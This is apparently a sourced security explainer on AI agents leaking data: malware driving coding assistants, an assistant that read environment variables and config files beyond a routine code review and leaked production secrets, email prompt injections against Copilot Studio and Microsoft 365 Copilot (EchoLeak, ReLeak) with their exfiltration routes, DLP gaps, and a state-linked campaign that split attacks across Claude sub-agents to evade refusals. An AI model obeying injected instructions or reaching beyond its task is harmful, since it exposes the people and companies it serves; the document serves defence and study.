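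A sandbox is stricter, because the operating system limits what the assistant's commands can do, however the assistant phrases them. It helps against this kind of search only if it restricts which files the assistant can read. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs locally in a sandbox that turns network access off by default and typically limits what the agent can touch to the current project. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, which reports an OpenAI engineer's explanation, describes an agent that can read files across the computer and write only in the project. That sandbox would not have stopped the malware's search. Blocking the assistant's network access would not have helped either, because the malware did the uploading itself.

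A sandbox that also restricts reading would have stopped it, as long as the malware could not start the assistant outside the sandbox. Codex users can now set such limits with the profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, which control what commands may read, write and contact. They can also choose full access, which turns off both the sandbox restrictions and the approval prompts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its own staff to use a sandboxed mode and restricts network destinations.

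The surest way to prevent the theft was to keep the malware off the machine. Kurmi describes a StepSecurity check that blocks package versions less than two days old, on the grounds that people usually discover malicious releases within a day. A developer who waited two days would have avoided every malicious Nx version. The Nx team has stopped using stored npm tokens to publish, and a person must now approve each release.

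These changes protected the npm packages but not everything else the team publishes. On 18 May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console was online for 39 minutes. Nx traced it to one contributor's computer, where a malicious package from another project had been installed a week earlier.

### The defaults in late 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic review earlier in 2026 as an option that users had to switch on. By late November it was the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Its classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text.

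This helps when hidden instructions have misled an assistant. It is less suited to malware like that in the Nx attack, which sends its request to the assistant as if the user had typed it. If the malware asks for a search for configuration files, the assistant does not go beyond the request by running one. The classifier might still judge the search suspicious, and the model might refuse it, but neither can compare the request with what the real user wanted.

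The malware ran the assistants non-interactively, sending a request and waiting for the result without opening a conversation. Claude Code now starts such runs in Manual mode by default and denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. A caller can still select the mode that skips approval unless an administrator has disabled it.

By default, Codex runs in a local sandbox with network access off, so it limits changes and outgoing data more firmly than reading. Claude Code also leaves it to the user to restrict reading files outside the project. With default settings, both assistants can probably search much of a developer's computer, largely because programming often requires it. A bug in a project may come from a library or settings file stored elsewhere.

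### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also expose secrets during ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a November case in which a developer's assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It gathered the computer's environment variables instead and read entire configuration files across ten sessions, leaking working production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. It later admitted the leak. TechRadar filed the story under the name of NordLayer, a security vendor, so the case may not be typical.

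Little in this case would have triggered the assistant's defences against misuse. Many of the assistants in the Nx attack refused because the request looked like a hunt for credentials, but reading settings is a normal step in a code review. Anthropic lets Claude Code read files in the working folder without approval, and restricting it to that folder would not protect passwords stored there. A warning in one session also did not reliably carry over to the next. An assistant that uses a remote model sends the text it reads to the company that runs the model, so a password can leave the computer before anyone decides to share it.

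Approval prompts have also caused leaks. When a Claude Code user approves a command and selects "don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. If the command contained a password, the rule could contain it too, and a developer who later published the project might publish the password. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets across 1,994 repositories. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), 1,122 of them were in the local settings files. Others were in shared settings, old versions of projects and saved conversations with agents.

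*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that posted screenshots, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. As in the Nx attack, the data ended up on GitHub, where anyone could collect it.

*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) argues that companies should treat helpful agents as potential insiders, because the standard definitions of an insider threat depend on access, not intent. It recommends sandboxes, fixed checks that run before an agent acts, and better handling of credentials. Better credential handling is probably the best first step against the accidental leaks. If a developer keeps production passwords in a separate vault and gives the assistant only a test password that expires within hours, the assistant can read every settings file in the project without exposing anything of lasting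 value.

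## Emails that made company agents hand over records

The Nx attacker had to get malware onto each victim's computer. Some company agents are much easier to reach because they are built to read messages from strangers. In 2025, two security companies showed that an outsider who could only send email could get company data out of a Microsoft product. Zenity attacked an agent that acts on every message it receives. Aim Security attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that acts only when an employee asks it a question.

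### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for making agents. The agent monitored an inbox for customer requests. For each one, it looked up the customer's earlier dealings with the firm, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the background. It ran without anyone approving the individual steps.

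Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a two-part report from mid-2025, describes a simplified replica. Any new email to the inbox started the agent. The agent had a file listing which employee looked after each customer account, a tool that fetched records from the CRM system Salesforce, and a tool that sent email. Each part had an obvious purpose, but together they made up the lethal trifecta.

### Why discovery came before collection

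PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, describes how researchers searched the target's website for support addresses. They wrote to these addresses and checked the automatic replies for signs of an agent rather than a person. They then sent an email with an instruction to reply to a different address of their choice. The reply arrived there, so before asking for any data, they knew that an agent was reading the mail, followed instructions from strangers and could write to outside addresses.

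Zenity's next email made the agent reply with the names of its knowledge sources, Copilot Studio's term for the files and sites an agent can consult. A slightly different email made it list its tools, which included the Salesforce and email tools and an internal tool that Copilot Studio uses to search knowledge sources.

The attacker needed these names because they could not browse the company's systems. An agent that receives a vague request for customer data may search the wrong place or carry on forwarding mail. A request that names the file and the tool is less likely to fail in these ways. Of the 14 steps in MITRE's record, four are discovery, two are collection and one is exfiltration. The agent emailed the attacker details that an intruder in an ordinary network would have to scan machines and list folders to learn, and many companies watch for that activity.

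This order gives a defender some warning. The agent sent the names of its tools to an outside address before it sent any customer record, so a company could check its agents' outgoing mail for those names. The check would take little effort, although an attacker could ask for the names in a disguised form. Keeping the names secret would probably help less, because they appear to be the standard ones for those connectors and anyone who has built a similar agent could guess them. The name of the account file would be harder to guess.

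### From the account file to Salesforce

Zenity then sent an email asking for the whole account file, and the agent replied with every row. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 at a time. A list of who handles which account can by itself help a fraudster pose as a customer's usual contact.

Another email told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. The agent replied with dozens of complete records, as many as fit in one message. It used the body of that reply both to stage the data and to send it out.

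Zenity describes this as the theft of the entire CRM, and MITRE also describes the agent retrieving every record. That may be true of a small test system. But at 50 records per email, an attacker would need 1,000 emails to take the records of a company with 50,000 customers, and would have to make the agent fetch a different batch each time. Someone might notice the emails in the mail logs, though probably not before the attacker had taken the first few hundred customers' details.

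The agent's permissions were much wider than its task. Each request concerned one customer, but the Salesforce tool could fetch anyone's records. The email tool could send to any address, though the agent was only meant to write to colleagues. Limiting the email tool to company addresses would have stopped the theft. It would also have stopped the discovery stage, since the attacker learned about the agent only from its replies.

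Zenity advises specifying which senders can trigger an agent. This works for an internal inbox but is awkward for customer service, where new customers write from unfamiliar addresses.

### Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on 24 April, after which Zenity's emails stopped working. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

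Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from tests that it was mainly a classifier that recognises injected instructions and keeps them from reaching the agent. Such a classifier does not change the open inbox or the broad tools, and Zenity expects attackers to find wordings that get past it. Later events partly support this expectation. According to Claw Times, Capsule Security found that SharePoint forms could carry injected instructions to Copilot Studio agents, and that Microsoft's January 2026 patch for this did not fully prevent data from leaving.

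Some caution about Zenity's report is reasonable. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), written by a specialist in Microsoft's office software, calls the report sobering but admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers because, it says, they too often exaggerate. Zenity also sells protection for Copilot Studio agents. Its marketing describes the agent in its demonstration as "misconfigured", while its research report warns that even correctly built agents are unsafe.

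These descriptions are compatible if Microsoft's showcase was badly configured, which is roughly what Zenity argues. But Zenity worked from a video and never tested McKinsey's agent, which may have had limits on its tools or recipients that the video did not show.

### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it something, it searches the material the employee can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant passages to its context and writes an answer. Outsiders cannot ask it questions, but they can send the employee an email, which Copilot can then search.

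*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, used an email to make Copilot hand over company records. The researchers sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Because an email about one subject would match few questions, the researchers wrote a long one that covered several routine personnel matters.

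Once Copilot retrieved the message, its context held both the attacker's text and the company's data. Copilot followed the hidden instructions, picked out the most sensitive item and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data towards the attacker.

Two safeguards should have blocked this last stage. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter didn't catch some ways of writing them. The browser was also supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one of them, a Teams site, would fetch an outside address on request, so a Microsoft server passed the data on. Claude Cowork's allow-list had a similar weakness.

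People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, but they did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot for help with normal work.

The attacker needed no discovery stage because Copilot had already gathered the relevant documents to answer the employee. The attacker could let Copilot choose the most valuable part without knowing any file names. But the attacker could not control when the employee asked a question, and could get only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents it had just retrieved. A web address also holds much less text than an email. EchoLeak was therefore better suited to stealing a password or the terms of a deal than a customer list, whereas Zenity's attacker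 could request particular records and then request more.

Aim Labs named the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Removing the need for a click was the more important advance, because training employees to avoid suspicious links offers no protection against EchoLeak.

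### The EchoLeak fix and the question of victims

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from external content.

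According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* Q&A page, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. Outsiders cannot easily repeat that check, and a victim would probably have noticed only a broken image.

Aim's researchers gave conflicting accounts of whether organisations could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. On their question-and-answer page, the researchers blame Copilot's default configuration and note that organisations can make Copilot ignore external email or apply data-loss rules. Both accounts could be right if the option to exclude external email arrived with the fix. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced something similar. Excluding external email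 would remove the attacker's way in, but would also stop Copilot from summarising messages from customers.

### What a researcher's demonstration can prove

Zenity and Aim Labs each proved that an email could make a company agent hand over records, and Microsoft confirmed their findings by fixing the flaws. Aim Labs's EchoLeak is the stronger result because it worked on a finished product in its default configuration. Zenity used the real Copilot Studio platform, but its own staff chose the agent's tools and permissions.

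As with the Supabase attack, neither demonstration can show how often attackers steal data this way. That would require knowing how many companies ran vulnerable agents, how many attackers tried and how many succeeded. The published accounts also do not give the researchers' own failure rate, so it is unclear how many emails Zenity needed to get the Salesforce records.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak against a real product, and there was no confirmed breach. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and contrast it with earlier work that had no confirmed breaches, which can make it sound like an actual breach. MITRE's record of the Zenity case is clearer because it classifies the case as an exercise.

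The lack of known victims is only modest evidence that nobody was attacked. Zenity's agent worked unattended and sent its replies through an approved tool, so a company could have lost records without realising it. But Microsoft fixed both flaws before the researchers published the details, so a criminal would have had to find them independently. Coordinated disclosure protects customers, but it also means that we can seldom learn much about real attacks from a published demonstration.

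### ReLeak in 2026

The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Aim's research team, now called Cato AI Labs, announced another set of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but the team found three new ways to send the data out.

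One attack again used the address of an image, but passed the data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, instead of Teams. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack from a few months earlier in which the data security company Varonis also passed data through Bing. That attack needed one click from the victim, and Microsoft patched the flaw in June. Cato's finding suggests that the patch left another route through Bing open.

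Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that data could also leave through Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot wrote. Copilot put the sensitive data into a link inside the document and saved the document in the company's own OneDrive or SharePoint storage. Microsoft's servers then processed the new file in the background and followed the link. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. This is staging in the traditional sense, because the data sits in a file before it leaves, but a defender would have had only minutes to find it.

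The most direct way to send data out was through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation states that this sandbox blocks outgoing traffic, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). But the researchers got it to send data straight to an outside server. Microsoft's customers could not have learned this from the documentation, and few would have thought to test it. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6.

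Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated documents on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The Bing route therefore stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything.

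Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published its research. Its statement is weaker than Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak because Cato cannot see most of Microsoft's logs. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the research under a headline about a new campaign to steal data from victims, which a hurried reader would mistake for news of an actual crime.

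Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the details largely support it. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks. Copilot's abilities to write documents and run code, which make it more useful, had also created new ways to get data out.

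The researchers used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work. Agents built in Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw affected them.

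## Data-loss rules in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak and its successors each closed one way to get data out of Copilot. Data-loss prevention (DLP) is a more general defence that many companies had long before they had an AI assistant. Its designers assumed that people would open documents one at a time and then attach, upload or copy them. Since 2025 Microsoft has been adapting its own version, Purview, to an assistant that can read thousands of documents on an employee's behalf.

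### How DLP works

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software has to recognise sensitive data before it can protect it. The simplest method is pattern matching. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so the software can discard most 16-digit strings that aren't card numbers. About one random string in ten still passes, so many rules also require a nearby word such as "expires". Pattern matching works well for passport and bank account numbers, which have a fixed format, but poorly for salaries, because a number such as 64,500 could also be a car's mileage.

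Document fingerprints help detect material that has no fixed format. The software reduces a known document, such as a blank appraisal form, to a compact set of codes and checks outgoing files against them. A completed form or a lightly edited copy will usually match, but a paragraph that paraphrases the contents will not.

Sensitivity labels remove the need to recognize sensitive data as it leaves. An employee or an automatic rule marks a file "Confidential" in advance, and later checks act on that label without examining the contents.

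Most of these checks run where data leaves an organization. A mail server inspects messages and attachments before sending them, software on each laptop monitors uploads and copying to USB sticks, and a web gateway inspects traffic leaving the network. Each can record the event, warn the user or block the transfer. In Microsoft's example, an employee who tries to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT is either blocked or shown a warning that they can override. Covering every exit takes a long time. Microsoft's device checks did not cover FTP and SFTP, two decades-old file-transfer methods, until autumn 2026, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance.

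### Why an agent strains the checks

An employee who opens a salary file they are allowed to open has not leaked anything, so a check on outgoing data has nothing to block. Once an agent has opened the same file, it can use the contents in any later tool call, so much of the collection is done before any data reaches that check.

The agent can also change the form of the data. For example, it might read a table of 40 salaries and write that the engineers earn £61,000 on average and that two of them earn more than their manager. That summary may be what an outsider wants, but it matches no number format or fingerprint, and it has no label unless the software attaches one.

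The agent uses accounts and channels that the company has approved, so its activity looks like the employee's. It may also avoid the routes by which data usually leaves the company, as in EchoLeak, where the data never passed through the mail server.

### What a label changes

A label does not necessarily stop Copilot from using a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled Highly Confidential even when no Copilot rule acts on that label.

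A label has more effect if it also encrypts the file. According to Microsoft, the employee then needs two rights, VIEW and EXTRACT, before Copilot will return the contents. Someone with only VIEW can read the file on screen but cannot have Copilot summarise it. This restriction applies in every Microsoft program, including those that a DLP rule does not cover. Withholding EXTRACT also stops people from copying text out of the file, which would be unworkable for a spreadsheet that a team edits every day. Double Key Encryption is stricter because the company holds one of the two keys and Microsoft cannot open the file alone, but the company has to run its own key service.

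Another label setting stops Office programs from sending a file's contents to Microsoft for analysis. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft extended it to every such feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Its effect on Copilot Chat is less clear. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Bertram quotes, the content remains available there and in Teams, but a test by the website Practical 365 found that Copilot Chat could cite such a document but not summarise it. The setting also weakens two other protections, automatic labelling and the warnings that DLP shows to users.

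*Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since 1 July, files generated by Copilot have inherited the highest label in the data used to make them. In a test with an invented company acquisition, Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation into a Word report, and the report received the same label. This simple form of tracking data by its origin is easy to undo, since an employee can replace the inherited label, or remove it if the company does not make labels compulsory.

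### What a Copilot policy excludes

A company needs a data-loss prevention policy written for Copilot to keep labelled material out of Copilot's answers without encrypting it. Microsoft began the general release of these policies in late June 2025 and left them off by default. The rule that blocks labelled material requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Bertram notes that a company with Copilot on the mid-range E3 plan cannot use this rule without an add-on.

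In a data-loss rule, an administrator chooses one or more labels, and Copilot leaves the contents of any file or email with one of those labels out of its answers. The rule applies in Copilot Chat, in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in Microsoft's prebuilt agents. It covers only files stored in SharePoint Online or OneDrive and emails sent since the start of 2025. Copilot can therefore still use the contents of a confidential email from 2024 or a calendar invitation of any date.

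In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed plans to extend the policy to Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks (not to be confused with Anthropic's Claude Cowork). The policy covered Cowork by November. The extension matters because Microsoft describes Cowork as carrying out many steps across several programs, so it can read a file and use the contents elsewhere within one task.

Even when the rule works, Copilot may still list the excluded file among its sources. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expressed hope that the new policies would fix this, because labels alone did not stop Copilot from finding a protected file through its title and other metadata. The finished rule still leaves the title visible, and a title such as "Redundancies in March" reveals most of the sensitive information.

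Other rules check the employee's prompt. If the prompt contains sensitive data such as a passport number, one rule makes Copilot refuse to answer, while a milder one lets it answer from internal material but blocks a web search. Bertram's *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that Copilot otherwise writes a search query based on the prompt and sends it to an outside service. Both rules check only the text the employee types, so they offer little protection against indirect prompt injection, in which the sensitive data usually comes from a document Copilot has retrieved.

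A newer rule is better suited to that problem. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes an August preview that lets administrators stop Copilot from using email from outside the company as source material. Like the original policy, it is off by default.

New rules also take time to work. Microsoft says a change to a Copilot policy can take up to four hours to take effect. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some policies took much longer in tests of the rule on external email and another that blocks file sharing with chosen people or domains. A rule added during an attack may therefore not work that day.

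### What remains outside

Unlabelled files are probably the largest gap, because the rule for files and emails depends entirely on labels. Microsoft can automatically label up to 500,000 files a day for each organisation. A company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days, and the automatic rules would still have to identify the sensitive ones. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would exclude some unlabelled files and emails from Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates it will arrive in January 2027.

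DLP also does not scan files that employees upload with a prompt. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a post on Information security and compliance, reports that this was still true in December and that DLP did not scan files linked in a prompt either, though Microsoft had announced a preview of scanning. The post advises security chiefs to treat local agents, which run on employees' own computers, as a new exfiltration channel. Microsoft recently expanded its discovery tools from 3 types of local agent to 60, which suggests that companies may be missing many of them.

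Copilot can also operate other programs by clicking and typing as a person would. In June 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Purview could detect Copilot uploading company data to an outside service such as Gmail in this way. Pilladi Padma Sai Manisha (2026), a moderator from Microsoft's external staff, replied that the documentation did not confirm any such control. One may still have existed, but a company could hardly rely on it without confirmation.

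### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, the label rule failed to exclude some confidential email. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising messages labelled confidential, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. The rule apparently still worked in other folders.

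On 10 February, Microsoft said that it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by the 24th. Some customers therefore had the fault for at least 20 days after the first report, and others perhaps for a month. Microsoft's advisory did not establish when the fault began. If the policy had contained the error since its general release, companies had relied on a faulty policy for six months or more.

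TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations it affected. According to GMX, Microsoft told the BBC that the users had written the messages themselves and that its access controls "remained intact". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the conversations below them, and so other people's words.

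Microsoft's account is reasonable in that Copilot was showing people messages they could already open, but these companies had instructed Copilot not to process such messages at all. One good reason for that rule is the risk of another attack like EchoLeak. While the fault lasted, a successful prompt injection could have reached labelled email that the rule should have blocked. No published account reports that this happened.

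The customers had applied their labels and set up their policies correctly, so they had nothing to fix. Only Copilot's code enforced the data-loss rule, and one mistake in that code removed the protection from two whole folders.

A second control would have helped only if it acted at a different point and covered the same data. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides entire SharePoint sites from Copilot but does not cover email. Encrypting messages without granting the EXTRACT right might well have failed too, because the person who encrypts a message normally keeps full rights to it. The rules on outgoing mail were more independent of the Copilot rules. Microsoft requires a separate policy for Copilot, so an error in applying that policy need not affect the check made when somebody sends a labelled message.

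Regular testing would also have helped. After the fix arrived, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. A company could repeat this test every week with one message in each folder. Even a fairly basic version would have found the fault if it covered Sent Items, an obvious place for confidential email.

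### Following a salary file

An example illustrates the limits of each rule. Suppose a company keeps 300 salaries in a SharePoint spreadsheet labelled Highly Confidential but not encrypted. Its Copilot policy excludes files with that label, and its mail policy blocks messages and attachments that have it. A finance manager can open the spreadsheet because somebody added a project group to the site three years ago.

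The manager asks Copilot Chat what the engineers earn. Copilot finds the spreadsheet, but the label rule stops it from using the contents, though the title may appear among the sources. Encrypting the spreadsheet without granting the manager the EXTRACT right, or hiding the site from Copilot, could also have blocked this read. The manager would still have permission to open the spreadsheet directly under any of these measures, so removing the old project group would have solved more of the problem than any rule about Copilot.

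Last spring, a colleague copied the engineers' rows from the pay spreadsheet into a budget note and did not label it. Copilot finds the note and summarises it, giving the average pay and naming the two highest earners. The label rule does not apply because the note has no label, and the prompt rules detect nothing because the question contains no card or passport number. The control planned for January might exclude the note if Purview had classified it as sensitive. That is more likely if the rows include national insurance numbers than if they contain only names and pay. DLP does not scan uploads, so uploading the original spreadsheet with the prompt could have produced the same summary.

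The manager then has Copilot draft an email to an outside recruiter and sends it. The mail server checks the message, but the summary has no label to inherit and too little of the original text to match a fingerprint. A rule based on the recipient could still hold the email, for example by requiring approval for all mail from the finance department to unfamiliar domains, but it would also delay a lot of ordinary business. If the manager had attached the original spreadsheet, the mail policy would have blocked it based on the label alone.

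An attacker could use a hidden instruction to lead an agent through the same steps. The attacker would have an advantage if a warning meant for the manager went unseen, or if the agent could send the summary by a route that the mail server does not check.

### The case for DLP

Many leaks involve no attacker, such as when an employee attaches the wrong spreadsheet or pastes customer records into a public chatbot to save time. The employee isn't trying to disguise the data, so it usually keeps a format or label that data-loss prevention (DLP) rules can recognise, and a warning is often enough to stop the leak. AI assistants make such accidents easier, which strengthens the case for warnings.

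The Copilot rules also slow down an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* argues that without them, one compromised account with a Copilot licence becomes a tool for stealing the organisation's most sensitive content. An intruder blocked by the rules can still open labelled files that the employee can open, but has to find and read them without Copilot's help, which gives the organisation more chances to notice the intrusion.

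Microsoft supplies a default policy that looks for sensitive data in prompts. According to its documentation, the policy starts in simulation mode, which only records matches. This is a sensible way to measure how often a rule would interrupt people before blocking anything, but an administrator who sees the policy listed could wrongly assume that it is already protecting data.

Purview's audit log records prompts and responses, when they occurred and which Microsoft service the employee was using. It can also record which stored files Copilot accessed and their labels. Copies of the prompts and responses stay in the employee's mailbox, where investigators can search them and prevent their deletion. After a suspected theft, a company could use these records to check whether Copilot had opened a salary file to answer an unrelated question, and to work out whose data it might have exposed.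 GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs, so investigators should compare Copilot's entries with other records before concluding that it never opened a file.

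## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

Purview's rules apply to an assistant that a company provides to its employees, so they do little against intruders who bring their own agent, as the group behind the September 2025 campaign did with Claude Code. Anthropic calls this group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic reported in November that the group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but it confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

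Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025 that most of the group's attempts had failed. His testimony, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), is the fullest public account of the campaign after Anthropic's own report. Early coverage both overstated and understated the group's success. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had prevented the attack.

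### How the group organised the work

The operators built a framework that took a target from a person and divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as testing a password or extracting data. It gave each job to a sub-agent, a separate instance of Claude. The framework also tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results. MCP servers connected the sub-agents to a browser, a remote command line and standard security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of these tools were open source, and the group wrote little malware of its own.

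Each task looked legitimate on its own. Professional security testers also check whether passwords work and look for weaknesses in servers, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive tests for a security company. A sub-agent with one small task had little information to suggest that this claim was false. Graham testified that the group also spread the work across many accounts and hid where its traffic came from.

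Claude's training to refuse harmful requests therefore failed, at least for a while, because each instance received only part of the attack. Anthropic, however, could compare activity across accounts. One of its automated systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, investigators banned the accounts they found. This ended the campaign on Claude, but a two-week delay leaves ample time for theft because an agent can extract a database's contents in an afternoon.

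### Collecting from a database

Anthropic found that Claude worked most independently during collection. In one example from its report, a database theft, Claude logged in with credentials it had gathered earlier, mapped the database's structure and queried the tables of user accounts. It extracted account details and password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords, and identified the accounts with the highest privileges. It also created a backdoor account so the group could return later.

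Claude then downloaded the complete results to a local system. After the download, it searched them for useful intelligence, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary report. The sequence took Claude 2 to 6 hours. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to exfiltrate.

An agent can copy data first and choose what matters later, because it can read the data with almost no effort from the operator, whereas a person who had to read everything they stole would have good reason to be selective. The activity logs support this, since far more data went into Claude than text came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

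It is less clear what the operator's approval controlled. The download came before it, and Anthropic does not specify whose machine the "local system" was. MITRE classifies the step as local staging, followed by approval and then exfiltration. If the machine belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim before anyone reviewed it, and the approval only determined what the group kept. Even if it belonged to the victim, any records Claude read to sort them had already left the victim's network, because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. MITRE's entry seems to allow for this, since it describes exfiltration "over Claude". A defender should not assume that the operator's review gave the victim extra time.

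The victim still had some chances to notice the intrusion, because it is strange for a familiar account to suddenly read the structure of a whole database, copy the user table and create a new account, whether a person or an agent is using it. Anthropic's report does not describe what the victims' monitoring recorded.

Claude's notes also let another operator resume the work after an interruption, because they listed the services Claude had discovered, the credentials it had gathered and the data it had extracted. Anthropic saw evidence that the group passed its lasting access to other teams once the first team had collected what it wanted.

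### What the operators decided

People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and decided how much data to exfiltrate and keep. Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

The report's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it is unclear what this measures. Graham described it as a share of tasks, while the report describes the remaining 10 to 20% as the operators' share of total effort. It does not seem to be a share of time. In the database example, the operator's part ranges from about 1% of the combined time (5 minutes against 6 hours) to about 14% (20 minutes against 2 hours).

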